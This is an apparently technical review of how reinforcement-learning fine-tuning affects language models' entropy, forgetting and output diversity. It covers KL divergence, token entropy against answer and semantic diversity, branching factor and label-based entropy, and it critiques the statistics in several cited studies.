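A model can become worse at predicting human writing just by becoming overconfident. In the toy example, sharpening the policy from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) raised its surprisal on human text from 1.121 to 1.557 nats, but the ranking of the tokens by probability did not change. If the sharpened policy scores the same text at temperature 3, its probabilities become about (0.51, 0.29, 0.20) and the surprisal returns to 1.122, so the policy had kept almost all its information about human writing.

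Li and colleagues tested whether RLHF models differ from their base models in more than confidence. They counted how many guesses a model needs to find the next word when it works down its list from most to least likely. Overconfidence alone can't change that number, because it leaves the order of the list the same. On LAMBADA, a set of stories in which the model must predict the last word, the average rose from 7.62 guesses for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model to 9.99 for its RLHF version, and from 6.18 to 8.64 for the 70-billion-parameter models. The RLHF models therefore differed from the base models in how they ranked the possible words as well as in confidence.

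A researcher can separate the two effects by finding the temperature at which each checkpoint best predicts a sample of human text, then comparing surprisal at those temperatures on a different sample. Any remaining increase isn't due to a uniform change in confidence.

### Does KL predict forgetting?

A rise in held-out surprisal might instead indicate forgetting, in which training on a new task damages skills the model already had. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide the best-known evidence on drift and forgetting in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty. They tried many training settings for each method, then tested the models on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, including tests of general knowledge, programming and instruction following.

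At the same performance on the new task, the GRPO models kept far more of their old skills. Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measurement that would explain the difference and settled on the forward KL between the original and trained models, measured on prompts from the new task. This KL rises and falls with the trained model's surprisal on the original model's answers. It is therefore close to held-out surprisal, except that the original model generates the text and the text concerns the new task.

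A curve based on this KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. The 96% that Lambert quotes comes from a much smaller experiment with an image classifier. The network first learned to recognise handwritten digits and clothing. It then trained only on telling odd digits from even ones, and an odd digit could be labelled as any odd digit, and an even digit as any even one. Many different sets of labels could therefore give perfect accuracy, some much closer than others to what the network already predicted.

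| Measurement in the classifier experiment | Share of variation in forgetting |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 96% |
| Reverse KL | 93% |
| Total variation distance | 80% |
| Change in internal activations | 52–55% |
| Change in weights | 34–58% |

Reverse KL did almost as well as forward KL, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer one direction. In the most convincing test, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels closest in KL to the network's original predictions and used them for supervised training. This network forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning, which suggests that how far a network moved from its original predictions mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

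Other language models show a weaker link between KL and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO led to less forgetting and smaller KL than supervised fine-tuning. But across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger KL did not always mean more forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) argues that KL between outputs doesn't fully predict forgetting, and that damage to the internal circuits behind a skill may help explain it.

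*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested several ways of teaching models new facts from documents. On a set of invented news articles, models with higher KL tended to forget more, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.54. On biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative, the lowest being −0.55. Each correlation was based on only six models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant. The results therefore neither support nor refute a link between KL and forgetting.

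Measuring the shift on the new task is convenient because nobody can list everything a model knew before. But Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a shift on the new task should damage old skills, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models. Measuring changes on a sample of old material is more direct. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data, and reports that a KL penalty on such data prevents forgetting better than ordinary training on the same text.

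A model can stop producing a pattern long before it loses the ability to predict it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences generated without some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the deleted rules in their own output. But when the context contained a deleted rule, they could still predict what might follow, and they lost that ability only after much longer training. The late Countdown models similarly completed solutions that they no longer began. Held-out surprisal on such text could stay almost unchanged after the first few tokens, even though the policy would never write it.

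## Can samples converge on one meaning while token entropy stays high?

A policy can give the same answer every time but vary the wording. Token entropy measures uncertainty about content and wording together, so it can stay level or rise as samples converge on one meaning if their wording becomes more varied.

### Meaning plus wording

Imagine sorting every text that a policy might write into groups with the same meaning. The probability of a text is then the probability of its group times the probability of that wording within the group. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and averaging over the policy's texts gives

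entropy of the text = entropy of the meaning + entropy of the wording given the meaning

A policy might finish a story with one of eight equally likely endings and have four equally likely wordings for each. It can write 32 equally likely texts, so its entropy is ln 32, or 3.47 nats. The choice of ending contributes 2.08 nats and the wording 1.39. A second policy always uses the same ending but has 32 equally likely wordings for it. Its entropy is also 3.47 nats, all from the wording. If every text is 50 tokens long, both policies average 0.069 nats per token.

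| Endings | Wordings of each | Entropy of the ending | Entropy of the wording | Total | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 2.08 | 1.39 | 3.47 | 0.069 |
| 1 | 32 | 0 | 3.47 | 3.47 | 0.069 |
| 1 | 64 | 0 | 4.16 | 4.16 | 0.083 |
| 8 | 1 | 2.08 | 0 | 2.08 | 0.042 |

If training moved a policy from the first row to the third, token entropy would rise even though seven of the eight endings had disappeared. Moving from the first row to the last would lower token entropy by 40% while keeping all eight endings.

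Even at a single position, entropy can be the same whether the likely tokens differ in meaning or only in wording. A policy that chooses evenly between "said" and "replied" has an entropy of 0.69 nats at that position, and so does one that chooses evenly between "lived" and "died".

Measuring the entropy of whole texts doesn't solve this problem either. *PrAg-PO* describes token entropy as a measure of local uncertainty and prefers the entropy of the whole sequence as a measure of diversity. Nobody can compute sequence entropy exactly, but adding up the token entropies along many samples gives an estimate. Even a perfect estimate would be 3.47 nats for both of the first two policies in the table.

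In longer texts, meaning usually accounts for a much smaller share of the entropy. In a 200-token story averaging 0.5 nats per token, the loss of seven of the eight endings would be offset if the entropy of the wording rose by about 2%.

The split depends on what counts as the same meaning. The formula holds for any grouping that puts each text in exactly one group, whether by the ending of a story, the final number in a calculation or the method that produced it. A policy might keep using all its methods while its final answers converge, so researchers who group texts differently can reach opposite conclusions about it.

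### Token entropy against answer entropy

The simplest way to group samples is by final answer, because a program can extract it. Wu and colleagues did this for five RLVR-trained models and the models they started from. Each model answered every question in five mathematics benchmarks 32 times. Answer entropy is zero if all 32 answers to a question agree and 3.47 nats if they all differ.

The table gives averages over the five benchmarks, before and after RLVR.

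| Trained model | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 54.5% → 65.4% | 10,422 → 6,479 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| DAPO-32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 1,426 → 4,989 | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |
| AceReason-7B | 69.2% → 75.2% | 7,745 → 6,995 | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2% → 74.7% | 7,745 → 10,096 | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |
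| AceReason-14B | 75.4% → 79.6% | 6,755 → 8,697 | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 |

Answer entropy fell for every model on every benchmark, meaning that the final answers converged. Token entropy fell in three of the models but rose in ProRL and DAPO-32B. Training for both used separate upper and lower clipping bounds, which can keep entropy from collapsing.

The two 7-billion-parameter models started from the same model, so they can be compared directly. On all five benchmarks, Skywork-OR1-7B had lower token entropy than AceReason-7B but slightly higher answer entropy. Choosing the model with higher token entropy would therefore have meant choosing the one with less varied answers.

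DAPO-32B is a clearer example than ProRL because of how their response lengths changed. Multiplying average length by average token entropy gives a rough total entropy per response. For DAPO-32B, this total rose from about 260 to 1,450 nats, so the text of its responses became much more varied while their final answers became less varied. For ProRL, the total fell from about 4,600 to 3,400 nats. Its responses became shorter, and its average token entropy could have risen just because it wrote fewer highly predictable tokens, such as repeated checks of the same result.

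The two entropies also come from slightly different distributions, because Wu and colleagues sampled the answers at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95 but computed token entropy from each model's full next-token distribution.

### Is agreement on an answer a loss?

Most of these questions have one correct answer, and RLVR rewards a policy for giving it. A perfect policy would have an answer entropy of zero, so a fall in answer entropy is partly an intended result of training. If a policy is right half the time and spreads its other attempts evenly over eight wrong answers, its answer entropy is 1.73 nats. If its accuracy rises to 80%, with its errors still spread evenly over the same eight answers, its answer entropy falls to 0.92 nats.

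Better accuracy can also raise answer entropy, if the right answer was rare before training. But where answer entropy fell, better accuracy probably doesn't explain all of the convergence. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, DAPO-32B's accuracy rose only from 24.6% to 32.5%, while answer entropy fell from 2.27 to 0.96 nats. The checker still rejected about two thirds of its attempts, so much of the new agreement was probably on rejected answers. Some of those may have been right but badly formatted. Others may have been unfinished responses, which Wu and colleagues all labelled "NA" and counted as the same answer. If many responses to a question hit the length limit, they would therefore look like agreement.

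Answer entropy also doesn't measure how a policy reached its answer. A policy that solved each problem in ten different ways would have an answer entropy of zero if all ten gave the same answer. These results show that token entropy and the variety of final answers can move in opposite directions, but not whether the trained models used fewer methods.

### Clusters of answers to factual questions

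Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, studied the same separation because it matters for detecting when a model is unsure. One method is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether its answers disagree. This fails if training has taught the model to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Liu therefore drew ten answers to each question from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and grouped similar answers into clusters. If all ten fall into one cluster, their agreement doesn't show whether they are correct.

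An experiment used 200 of the questions to track a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model through the two training stages that produced the chat model Zephyr.

| Stage | Token entropy | Questions with a single cluster | Average clusters in ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.175 | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| After SFT | 1.055 | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| After SFT and DPO | 0.776 | 4.0% | 8.01 |

DPO left the model in Liu's study with 66% of its token entropy and 86% of its clusters. Ten answers to a question still formed about eight clusters on average, and only eight of the 200 questions had a single cluster. Liu concludes that DPO made responses collapse while leaving much of the token entropy, but both measurements fell, so the result doesn't show diversity disappearing while token entropy stays high.

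This evidence has other weaknesses. Liu computed token entropy from only the ten most likely tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1, which probably understates entropy most for the base model. Liu also measured entropy on text generated by always choosing the most likely token, but formed the clusters from separate samples at temperature 1. DPO is not reinforcement learning in the strict sense, since it learns from fixed pairs of answers rather than from the policy's own outputs.

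A second series of models, from Llama 3.1 to Tülu 3, did include RLVR. The share of questions with a single cluster was 0% in the base model and after SFT, and 0.5% at the end. The average number of clusters fell from 9.46 to 9.02 after SFT, then recovered to 9.31 after DPO and RLVR. By this measure, the complete training process reduced diversity very little.

Liu found a much larger effect in Qwen3-14B. The share of questions whose samples all fell into one cluster rose from 1.0% in the base model to 28.5% in the instruction-tuned version, and the average number of clusters per question fell from 9.26 to 3.58. The stage-by-stage entropy measurements cover only the Zephyr models, so we don't know how much token entropy Qwen lost during instruction tuning.

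### How the clustering method changes the result

The clusters in these comparisons measure meaning only indirectly, because the program grouped two answers if they shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. If A resembled B and B resembled C, all three went into one cluster, even if A and C had little in common. "It is safe" and "It is not safe" would probably count as the same answer, while two paraphrases with different vocabulary might not.

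Liu also tried methods designed to capture meaning, and the share of questions with a single cluster varied widely. On 790 questions, comparing embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, produced a single cluster for 79%, compared with 40% for the character-pair method. On a subset of 200 questions, using language models that judge whether one sentence implies another produced a single cluster for only 6 to 9%, compared with 28.5% for the character-pair method.

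For 322 of the 790 questions, the answers formed several clusters when compared by character pairs but only one when compared by embeddings, which suggests that the wording varied but the meaning stayed the same. For example, a model gave ten answers to a question about eating watermelon seeds, and all of them said, in different words, that the seeds pass through harmlessly. When asked what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride, it sometimes gave the popular quotation about the British and sometimes the historical one about "the Regulars".

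It is uncertain how many of the 322 are like the watermelon question. When a language model checked a sample of questions with a single embedding cluster, only 19% of the pairs of answers implied each other. That test is strict, because one extra detail is enough to fail it, but the rate was not much lower, at 9%, for questions with several clusters. Liu also compared two embedding models on 50 questions. Convergence was common with both, which found a single cluster for 78% and 92% of the questions, but the correlation between their cluster counts was only 0.03, so the results hardly matched on which questions converged.

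Some of the agreement also came from cutting answers short. On 50 questions, the share whose answers formed a single cluster when compared by character pairs fell from 32% with a 40-token limit to 8% with a 200-token limit. The reported share of single-cluster questions also rises from 28% to 55% as the similarity required to group answers increases from 0.3 to 0.5. A stricter requirement should split clusters and lower that share, so the result suggests a mistake in either the analysis or its description.

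One result does support a real difference between token entropy and agreement among samples. On the questions where all ten answers formed one character-pair cluster, the number of clusters couldn't help identify errors. Token entropy still helped slightly. A randomly chosen wrong answer had higher token entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

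### Varied wording and similar content in Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks and measured wording and meaning separately in each set of 16 answers. They calculated semantic diversity as the average distance between the answers' embeddings, and lexical variety as the number of different sequences of one to five tokens in the whole set, adjusted for length.

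The table compares the base model with the final Think model, which reasons before it answers. The measurements for the Think model cover only the text after its reasoning.

| Task | Lexical variety | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.23 → 0.80 | 0.54 → 0.20 |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | 0.24 → 0.74 | 0.41 → 0.09 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.37 → 0.59 | 0.28 → 0.09 |
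| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.45 → 0.32 | 0.17 → 0.05 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.59 → 0.46 | 0.29 → 0.09 |

On stories, the trained model's vocabulary became far more varied while its stories became much more alike. Karouzos and colleagues describe the collapse as semantic rather than lexical, and the first three rows support this description. On mathematics and this programming task, however, both measures fell.

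The study measured lexical variety, not token entropy, so its results show that varied wording can accompany similar content, but not how token entropy changed. Lexical variety can also rise without the 16 answers becoming more different from one another. Base models often repeat themselves within a story, which adds tokens without adding new sequences. A model that stopped repeating itself would score higher even if its 16 stories had the same plot.

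Embeddings may also miss important differences. "You should" and "you shouldn't" have similar embeddings because they are about the same subject. On PRISM, the Think model's answers had very similar embeddings, but a classifier that compared their sentences found slightly more contradiction than agreement. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected different opinions or incoherent answers.

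### Which training stage caused the loss?

The Olmo 3 family includes two series of models that went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, and a third that went straight from the base model to RLVR. The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over all 15 tasks.

| Series | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
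| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, without SFT or DPO | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Reinforcement learning caused little of the loss in any of the three. In the Think series, it reduced lexical variety on nearly every task while semantic diversity recovered slightly, which is the opposite of the pattern in the stories.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the large early loss in the Think series to its SFT examples, which came from only two other models. The Instruct examples came from more sources. The two series aren't independent, though, because Instruct training started from the Think SFT model. Instruct's 38% loss is therefore a partial recovery from that model's 62% loss.

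To test whether reasoning before answering made the answers more alike, they also prevented the Think models from writing any reasoning. Accuracy dropped, by 18 percentage points on GSM8K for example, but semantic diversity didn't recover overall, so the convergence wasn't caused simply by the presence of reasoning in the output.

On these tasks, the RL-Zero models may have kept their variety largely because training hadn't changed them much, so their 93% doesn't prove that reinforcement learning preserves diversity. They scored between 50% and 61% on GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

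### Fewer mistakes or fewer correct answers?

A set of 16 answers can become less diverse because the policy makes fewer different mistakes, or because its correct answers become more alike. For example, suppose a base model solves a problem four times by method A and four times by method B, and gives eight different wrong answers. The effective number of different answers is 8 for the base model, 2 for a policy that uses each method eight times, and 1 for a policy that uses only method A. Both policies have lost most of the base model's variety, but the first has lost only wrong answers, while the second has also lost method B.

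Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects by measuring semantic diversity among all the answers and among only the correct ones. If diversity falls by the same amount in both, correct answers have become more alike. If it falls only in the full set, the policy has mainly removed mistakes. They calculated that narrowing among correct answers accounted for 57 to 64% of the loss in mathematics and less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming tests. The figures given earlier, 83% for following instructions and 38% for the short programs of MBPP, come from the same analysis.

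These percentages depend on how they are calculated. On MBPP, the published averages for the Think model fall from 0.291 to 0.089 among all answers and from 0.196 to 0.064 among correct ones. Dividing the second fall by the first gives 65%, well above the reported 38%. The comparison among correct answers also leaves out any problem that a model solved fewer than two times, so the averages for the base and trained models may cover different problems.

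Measuring diversity across all answers can hide narrowing as well as exaggerate it. One RL-Zero model's accuracy on HumanEval rose from 18% to 66%, and its overall semantic diversity rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.44. But diversity among correct programs fell from 0.12 to 0.07.

Narrowing among correct answers may matter when a system samples several answers and takes a majority vote. Two of the Olmo models, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning, each answered about 49% of a set of algebra problems correctly on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as diverse, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for the Think model. The spread of wrong answers also affects voting, so correct-answer diversity may not explain the whole difference.

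### When does token entropy limit diversity?

Stable token entropy is not evidence that a policy has kept its diversity. The clearest counterexample is DAPO-32B, whose token entropy rose on average while its final answers converged. However, token entropy and diversity often do move together. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found such a link across sampled texts, and *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found one during reinforcement learning.

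Very low entropy over a whole text limits how much its meaning can vary. The entropy of the wording can't be negative, so the entropy of the meaning can't exceed the total. If a policy's complete answers have a total entropy of 0.5 nats, their meanings are no more varied than about 1.6 equally likely alternatives. This limit is useful for one-word replies and multiple-choice questions, where wording varies little. In long answers, the total is usually too large for the limit to matter, even when the average per token is low.

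## How well does token entropy predict diversity, and what predicts it better?

When several models answer the same prompt, the ones with higher token entropy usually give more varied answers. The strength of this relation depends on the models, the prompts and the measure of variety, and fine-tuning seems to change it. Measures that compare finished answers better reflect the variety a reader would notice, but they take more computation and can still rank sets of answers in the wrong order.

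### The dispute over GPT-3

In 2022, janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post about OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When a prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model concentrated its probability on 97, while the older davinci model spread its probability much more widely. Janus suspected that RLHF was the cause. Janus added a correction after it emerged that OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples, without RLHF. By then, other posts were taking the link between RLHF and mode collapse for granted.

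The 2023 reply from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared text-davinci-002 with its base model, code-davinci-002, and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. As noted earlier, the RLHF model didn't collapse onto 97, and the base model's entropy wasn't consistently the highest. The reply also rechecked another of the 2022 post's examples of collapse, a story that tended to end with a character leaving. Davinci ended the story that way in six of ten attempts at temperature 0.3, and got stuck in repetition in three others.

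Both sides conceded some points. The reply first used davinci as the base model, but commenters pointed out that the two fine-tuned models descended from code-davinci-002. Davinci had by far the lowest entropy on one prompt, and that result disappeared with the correct base model. The reply's author said they had never meant to call the collapse results wrong, and added that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed an RLHF model with lower entropy. This left a narrower claim, that nobody had given a strong reason to expect more collapse from RLHF than from supervised fine-tuning.

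One commenter thought the reply had measured the wrong thing. In the commenter's own tests, text-davinci-003 wrote the same kind of sentimental poem whatever the request, while text-davinci-002 easily varied its topics and forms. The commenter recalled an example from the researcher Paul Christiano, in which every story a model writes ends in a wedding party. Stories can reach a wedding in many ways, so per-token entropy could stay as high as before. The commenter suggested comparing embeddings of whole samples instead. The reply's author had already tried this with OpenAI's embedding model, but gave up because the model placed similar completions far apart.

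The two arguments apply to different kinds of prompt. A number can't be reworded, so the reply was a fair but small test for random numbers, and it provides very little evidence about stories.

### A regression on 2,400 cases

The best evidence that entropy predicts diversity comes from *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (May 2026). It covers the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Each of these six models gave 100 answers to each prompt, with 100 prompts for each of four tasks (mathematics, programming, sentence completion and stories), making 2,400 combinations of model, task and prompt.

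For each combination, the paper compares the entropy rate, which is the average token entropy within an answer, with semantic diversity, measured as the average distance between the answers' embeddings. Longer answers can affect both, so the regression adjusts for length as well as for the task, the prompt and the model family. Leaving out those adjustments, the fitted relation is

ln [D / (1 − D)] = 0.688 R + 1.323 R × F + …

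where D is semantic diversity, R is the entropy rate in standard deviations from its mean, and F is 1 for a fine-tuned model and 0 for a base model. The slope is 0.688 for base models and 0.688 + 1.323 = 2.011 for fine-tuned ones, which is nearly three times as steep. If diversity starts at 0.30, one more standard deviation of entropy raises it to 0.46 in a base model and to 0.76 in a fine-tuned model.

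However, one standard deviation of entropy is a very large change. The paper's averages for each model and task imply that it is about 0.7 nats per token, while the fine-tuned models' entropy averaged only about 0.5 nats overall. Few training runs would raise entropy that much without breaking the model.

The paper concludes that fine-tuned models turn token uncertainty into semantic diversity more efficiently, but its result could also come from a curved relationship between entropy and diversity that is the same in every model. Suppose diversity rises from 0.1 to 0.3 as entropy goes from 0 to 0.5 nats, but only from 0.3 to 0.4 as entropy goes from 0.5 to 2 nats. The curve is then six times as steep over the first range as over the second. Fine-tuned models are mostly at the low-entropy end, averaging below 0.8 nats in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task, while base models averaged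 above 1.3 nats in nine of the twelve. A straight line fitted to each group would therefore be steeper for fine-tuned models even if fine-tuning had only lowered their entropy.

The paper repeated the analysis in several ways, and both slopes stayed positive throughout:

| Version of the analysis | Base slope | Fine-tuned slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.688 | 2.011 | 2.9 |
| Top 5,000 tokens at each step instead of the top 100 | 0.562 | 2.059 | 3.7 |
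| Another embedding model | 0.295 | 1.356 | 4.6 |
| Another diversity score from the same embeddings | 0.576 | 1.615 | 2.8 |
| Five worked examples in each prompt | 0.115 | 0.598 | 5.2 |
| A language model groups the answers by meaning | 0.659 | 1.104 | 1.7 |

We can therefore be fairly confident in the direction of the result, but not in its size. With worked examples in the prompt, entropy barely predicted the diversity of base models. The difference between base and fine-tuned models is smallest in the version that relies on a language model's judgement instead of embeddings.

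That last version also separates comparisons between models from comparisons between prompts, which the others mix together. On the same prompt, models with higher entropy gave more varied answers, as the table shows. But prompts on which the six models had higher entropy on average didn't get more varied answers. The slope across prompts was −0.29 for base models, which is indistinguishable from zero, and −0.83 for fine-tuned ones. Entropy might therefore help a researcher choose between two models but not find the prompts on which a model repeats itself.

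The study can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because it compares released models whose fine-tuning combined several stages. It also doesn't follow any model from checkpoint to checkpoint, as someone monitoring a training run would. At the same length and an average entropy rate, fine-tuned models gave less diverse answers than base models. If the same pattern holds at 0.5 nats, a researcher who used a base model to estimate the diversity of answers at that entropy would overestimate it for a fine-tuned model.

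### Entropy at the first token

Some researchers measure entropy only at the first position of the answer. This takes one forward pass per prompt and no sampling. Every checkpoint also gets the same context, so changes in the text the policy generates can't affect the comparison.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (January 2026) tracked first-token entropy and answer diversity in Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. After supervised fine-tuning, the model went through several epochs of GRPO, with a reward model scoring its answers. First-token entropy fell with every epoch. To measure diversity, the study sampled several answers per prompt and compared their embeddings, using one set for meaning and another for style. Diversity in both meaning and style fell throughout training.

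This is weak evidence that first-token entropy tracks diversity, since both could fall as training goes on. A stronger test would be to check whether the runs or prompts that lost the most entropy also lost the most diversity. The first token may also reflect little more than style. For example, the trained model that opened all its answers with "Alright" would have had a first-token entropy near zero no matter how varied its mathematics was.

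Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, asked whether entropy before reinforcement learning can identify a model that will train badly. They fine-tuned two programming models on worked solutions for between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs and measured first-token entropy on 40 programming problems. They then gave every checkpoint the same 400 steps of GRPO, with three random seeds each.

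| Model | SFT epochs | Entropy before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Best pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| | 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| | 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| | 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| | 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 1.0 | 0.399 | 35.1% | 86.1% |
| | 5.8 | 0.185 | 41.3% | 88.8% |

Developers normally start reinforcement learning from the checkpoint with the highest pass@1. For the Qwen model, that checkpoint was the worst choice, and it also had the lowest entropy, 0.120 nats. The DeepSeek checkpoints all averaged at least 0.185 nats, and all of them trained well.

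The explanation starts from the fact that GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward. With eight answers per group and a success rate of p, the chance of such a group is

(1 − p)⁸ + p⁸

A group of eight answers is wasted when all eight get the same reward. At the Qwen checkpoint's initial success rate of 18.7%, about 19% of groups are wasted. By step 200 its success rate had fallen to 2%, which raises the wasted share to 85%. Aphale and Liu think the decline started because low entropy made the eight answers nearly identical. But eight different wrong programs would also get the same reward, so wasted groups don't show that the answers were alike.

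Aphale and Liu propose treating a checkpoint as high-risk if its entropy is below 0.18 nats. They chose this threshold from one seed of the Qwen runs, but even in that seed the rule missed the 3.8-epoch checkpoint, which had an entropy of 0.192 and the second-worst result. It also flagged the 1.9-epoch checkpoint, which they recommend as the best point to stop supervised fine-tuning. None of the DeepSeek checkpoints fell below the threshold on average, but their entropy more than halved between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs with no harm to the final result. Their much higher success rates would explain that on their own.

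Across Aphale and Liu's 15 Qwen runs, pass@1 predicted the best pass@10 slightly better than entropy did, with a rank correlation of −0.75 against 0.69, although their workshop slides state the opposite. The correlation for pass@1 was negative, whereas developers assume it is positive. The best pass@10 is also a noisy measure. When Aphale and Liu tested the trained models again with 128 samples per problem, the 1.0-epoch checkpoint scored 59.7% and the 5.8-epoch checkpoint scored 55.3%, a far smaller gap than the one in the table.

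In Aphale and Liu's most useful experiment, higher entropy didn't help reinforcement learning. They retrained the worst checkpoint with label smoothing, which teaches a model to leave a little probability on every token in the vocabulary. This raised its entropy, and its pass@1 before reinforcement learning rose to 60.0%, but its pass@10 during GRPO never exceeded 21.4%, the lowest of any run. Entropy rises whether a model spreads probability over thousands of irrelevant tokens or over several good approaches, but only the second gives reinforcement learning useful alternatives to reinforce.

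Pass@10 doesn't measure diversity, so while the screen may help developers avoid a failed run, it isn't evidence that low entropy predicts answers with the same meaning.

### Branching factor

A branching factor expresses entropy as a number of choices per token. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, picture all the responses a model might write as a tree, with a fork wherever the next token is uncertain. The branching factor is the number of options at each step that would give an evenly branching tree the same effective number of paths:

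branching factor = exp(total entropy of a response / number of tokens)

This is the same conversion as perplexity, applied to the model's entropy along its own responses.

To estimate it, Yang and colleagues sample 50 responses to each prompt. For short responses, they calculate the entropy at every position. For long ones, they use the average surprisal of the sampled tokens instead, which requires only one probability per position. They prove that average surprisal and average entropy get closer as a response gets longer. Most of the computation therefore goes into generating the 50 responses, and a training program that already samples in groups has done part of that work.

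In tests on Llama models, alignment training cut the branching factor to between a half and a fifth of the base model's, which corresponds to a fall in entropy of 0.7 to 1.6 nats per token. At the start of a response, the branching factor could fall much further, from 12 to 1.2. It also tended to decline over the course of a response, in both base and aligned models. When a base model continued a short opening written in an aligned model's style, its branching factor dropped quickly without any retraining. Low entropy late in a response may therefore come from the text already written, and doesn't necessarily mean that training changed the probabilities at that point.

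The branching factor is the exponential of token entropy, so it ranks models in the same order and can't predict diversity any better. Its unit is easier to picture, but it can still be high for a policy that ends every story with a wedding, or for one that writes nonsense.

The branching factor also depends heavily on how many unlikely tokens the sampler allows. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, the base Llama model's branching factor on stories was 8.2 with sampling limited to the 100 most likely tokens and 17.9 with the 5,000 most likely. For the instruction-tuned model, the values were 3.1 and 6.0. The relative drop from the base model to the tuned one was similar under both limits, but a reader who compares an 8 from one paper with a 6 from another could rank the two models wrongly if the papers used different limits.

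Nor does a lower branching factor always mean fewer possible texts. On stories, instruction tuning cut the branching factor of Gemma-3-12B by 75%, while the total entropy of a response rose by 29%, mainly because the tuned model wrote longer stories. (With 5,000 tokens, the rise was only 4%, which is within the margin of error.)

### Entropy over groups of meaning

Semantic entropy removes the wording before it measures anything. A researcher samples several answers to one prompt, sorts them into groups with the same meaning, and calculates

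semantic entropy = −Σ q ln q

where q is the share of the answers in each group. Ten stories that fall into groups of five, three and two have a semantic entropy of 1.030 nats. Ten paraphrases of a single story have a semantic entropy of 0, whatever their token entropy was.

The difficult step in producing the last row of the regression table is sorting the answers by similarity. A language model judged whether pairs of answers were similar, trying both orders because judges can favour whichever text comes first. Each set of 24 answers has 276 pairs, so it needs up to 552 judgements, or up to about 1.3 million across 2,400 sets. Repeating this every few training steps would take a lot of compute.

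In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) used a method that requires less work, because the work grows with the number of stories rather than the number of pairs. Their judge gave each story one-word labels for eight attributes, including its genre, location, main character's name and narrative structure. They calculated the entropy of the labels for each attribute and averaged the eight results.

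They applied this to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. Asking a model to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one response, increased variety, but not to the base model's level. The comparison covers all of each model's post-training, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of reinforcement learning.

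Labels measure diversity only in the attributes they cover. None of the eight attributes is the story's ending, so if a model ended every story with a wedding, the labels would show this only if the wedding changed another label, such as the one-word summary.

Averaging entropy over attributes can also hide a collapse onto a few templates. If a model alternates between two fixed stories, one about a girl in a forest and one about a detective in a city, each of the eight attributes takes two values equally often, so the average entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A model that chose between the same two values independently for each attribute, with equal probability, would have the same average but could write 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Counting the distinct combinations of labels would distinguish the two models.

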